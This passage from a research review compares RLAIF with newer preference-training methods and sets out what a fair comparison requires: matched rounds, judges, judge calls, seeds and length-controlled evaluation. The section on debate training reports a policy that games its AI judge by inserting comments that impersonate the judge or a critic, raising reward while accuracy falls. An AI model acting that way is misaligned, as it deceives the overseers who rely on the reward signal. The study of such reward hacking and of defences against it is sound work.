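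The paper also contains an early version of Sharma and colleagues' test. One baseline is SFT on the data model's answers to prompts asking for good ones. When LLaMA 30B generated the data, both human and GPT-4 evaluations gave RLCD a larger lead over this baseline than over RLAIF on every task. This suggests that RLAIF was stronger than the SFT baseline, though the paper did not compare them directly. LLaMA 30B had no instruction training, so its answers were much less worth imitating than GPT-4's.

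*Curriculum-RLAIF* later compared the two methods using Llama 3.3 70B as RLAIF's judge, and RLCD's large lead disappeared. RLAIF was ahead by 1 to 4 points for policies of 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the results were mixed at 2 billion. Several of these differences are within the spread between runs.

### Recent comparisons

The table lists three later experiments, which cover one-round, iterative and continuous RLAIF. The row for Wang, Wang and colleagues gives the Llama 3.1 8B result from their self-rewarding experiment, described earlier.

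| New method | Judge | Rounds | Labels | Lead over RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Curriculum-RLAIF* | Llama 3.3 70B | One for both | Judge labels all of the baseline's pairs and a quarter of the new method's | 4–9 points in win rate against the base model |
| Temporal self-rewarding (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | The policy itself | Four for the baseline, two for the new method | New method also scores answers from two other models | 8.0 points in length-controlled win rate |
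| Debate (Kenton and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Every training step | Eight verdicts per answer for both | 2.1 points in peak accuracy |

#### Training the reward model from easy to hard

*Curriculum-RLAIF* first trains the reward model on RLCD-style pairs, whose responses are easy to tell apart. It then uses pairs that set an ordinary response against a deliberately good or bad one, and finishes with ordinary pairs labeled by the judge. Every method used the same number of pairs. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, compared the policies with their base models on 1,000 prompts, and each result is an average over five runs.

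The experiment has two RLAIF baselines, which differ only in how the judge labels the pairs. In the first, modeled on Constitutional AI, the judge uses randomly chosen principles. In the second, the judge reasons before labeling and sees each pair in both orders. The second baseline beat the first by 1 to 6 points. The new method beat the second by 4 to 9 points and the first by 8 to 13, so using only the first baseline could have nearly doubled the apparent improvement.

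As a control, the researchers shuffled the four stages. The 2B policy then won 85% of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 92% in the proper order and 83% for ordinary RLAIF. The 8B policy did slightly worse with shuffled stages than with ordinary RLAIF. The new pairs therefore added little on their own, and the gain seems to have come from their order.

#### Adding a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with an RLAIF baseline on competition mathematics, where the final answers can be checked. Neither method uses the correct answers in training. In the baseline, the policy writes a solution, a weaker judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right, and the reward is the share of favorable votes. This is close to direct RLAIF. In the debate version, a second copy of the policy writes a short critique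 before the judge votes. If the solution earns a reward of $r$, the critique earns $1-r$, and training in both roles updates the same model.

The baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Debate's accuracy stayed close to its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% for debate, 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The 2.1-point lead over the baseline understates the benefit to a developer who has no correct answers and so can't tell when to stop training the baseline.

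This is a strong test in several respects. Both arms used the same frozen judge, the same number of votes per answer and fresh samples, and an answer checker measured the outcome. But debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solution writer. Slower learning could delay reward hacking, so a baseline with the same settings would be a useful control. Kenton and colleagues ran the baseline with three random seeds and debate in four variants. They estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same question as independent.

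The debate game also needed a word limit. Without one, critiques grew long and won on almost every prompt because the judge preferred verbose text.

In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, Kenton and colleagues tested a form of RLAIF in which the judge chose between two solutions instead of voting on one. The policy learned to exploit the judge even faster. For this test, they reduced the baseline's votes from eight to seven so that both versions used the same number of judgments.

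### The gain from resampling

The most important confound arises when a method that draws new responses during training faces one-round RLAIF. The new method then gets the credit for resampling, which RLAIF could have used too. Let $V_1$ be the score of one-round RLAIF, $V_K$ the score of RLAIF with $K$ rounds, and $V_{\text{new}}$ the score of a new method that also uses $K$ rounds. Then

$$V_{\text{new}}-V_1=(V_{\text{new}}-V_K)+(V_K-V_1).$$

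Only the first term on the right belongs to the new idea. A paper that reports just the left side can't separate the two.

Extra training rounds alone can produce large gains. In Tsai and colleagues' iterative DPO runs with GPT-4o as judge, the second and third rounds together added 6.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. If a three-round method beats one-round DPO by that much, its lead might come entirely from the extra rounds. Online DPO's wide lead over RLAIF in Guo and colleagues' four-way comparison is ambiguous in the same way.

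Besides resampling, many iterative methods update the reference model, which weakens the KL penalty. In the three-answer example from the section on resampling, the weaker penalty helped in the second round only because new labels had corrected the reward model. Halving $\beta$ in the first round, with no new data, lowers the average true score from 0.46 to −0.15 because the policy produces the overrated answer C more than half the time. A single-round control with a smaller $\beta$ shows how much of a gain depends on the new labels.

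Some papers avoid the problem by resampling in the baseline too. *PILAF* (2025) proposes a way to choose the responses that annotators compare. In its iterative DPO experiment, the method is identical to ordinary sampling in the first round, so every run starts the second round from the same model, and later differences can't come from an extra round. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compares its method, DAR, with offline DPO and with online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC. It plots win rates throughout training, over three seeds. The online baselines needed much longer training, so an early cut-off would have exaggerated DAR's lead.

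### What a fair comparison requires

A new method that resamples needs at least three rivals, each of which answers a different question.

| Rival | What the new method's lead over it measures |
|---|---|
| SFT on the judge's own answers | The benefit over copying the judge |
| One-round RLAIF | The combined effect of resampling and the new idea |
| Iterative RLAIF with the same number of rounds | The effect of the new idea |

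All the arms should start from the same model and use the same prompts. The RLAIF arms and the new method should also share a judge, including its prompt and its method for canceling position bias, and experimenters should tune the learning rate and $\beta$ of each with equal effort. For the SFT arm, the judge writes an answer to every prompt the other arms use. If that arm performs best, the experimenters should repeat the preference training from the SFT model it produced, as Sharma and colleagues did on a smaller scale, to see whether feedback still helps.

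Methods trained on the same number of prompts can use different numbers of judge calls. If RLAIF samples two responses to each of 60,000 prompts and the judge reads every pair in both orders, that takes 120,000 calls, whether the prompts are used all at once or in three rounds of 20,000. A new method that samples four responses per prompt and compares all six pairs in both orders needs 720,000 calls for the same prompts. A fair comparison would either give the new method 10,000 prompts or let RLAIF sample and compare four responses as well. Judge calls can't be equalized for a method like RLCD, which uses no judge, so the paper should report the total compute for each method, including generating responses.

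The final evaluation should use human raters or a different judge, preferably from another developer, because the training judge would favor a policy that had learned its biases. Where correct answers exist, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, checking outputs against them is better still. Win rates should also be corrected for length. On Lee and colleagues' summaries, this correction removed more than half of RLAIF's advantage over SFT. The final checkpoint should be chosen by the same rule in every arm, without using the test prompts.

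The result varies by chance with both the evaluation prompts and the training run. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, the figure Sharma and colleagues give for Llama 7B. Training adds variation that more evaluation prompts don't reduce, because two runs that differ only in their random seed produce different policies. If runs of the same method have a standard deviation of one point, two methods with three seeds each must differ by about 2.3 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With five seeds each, the required difference is about 1.5 points.
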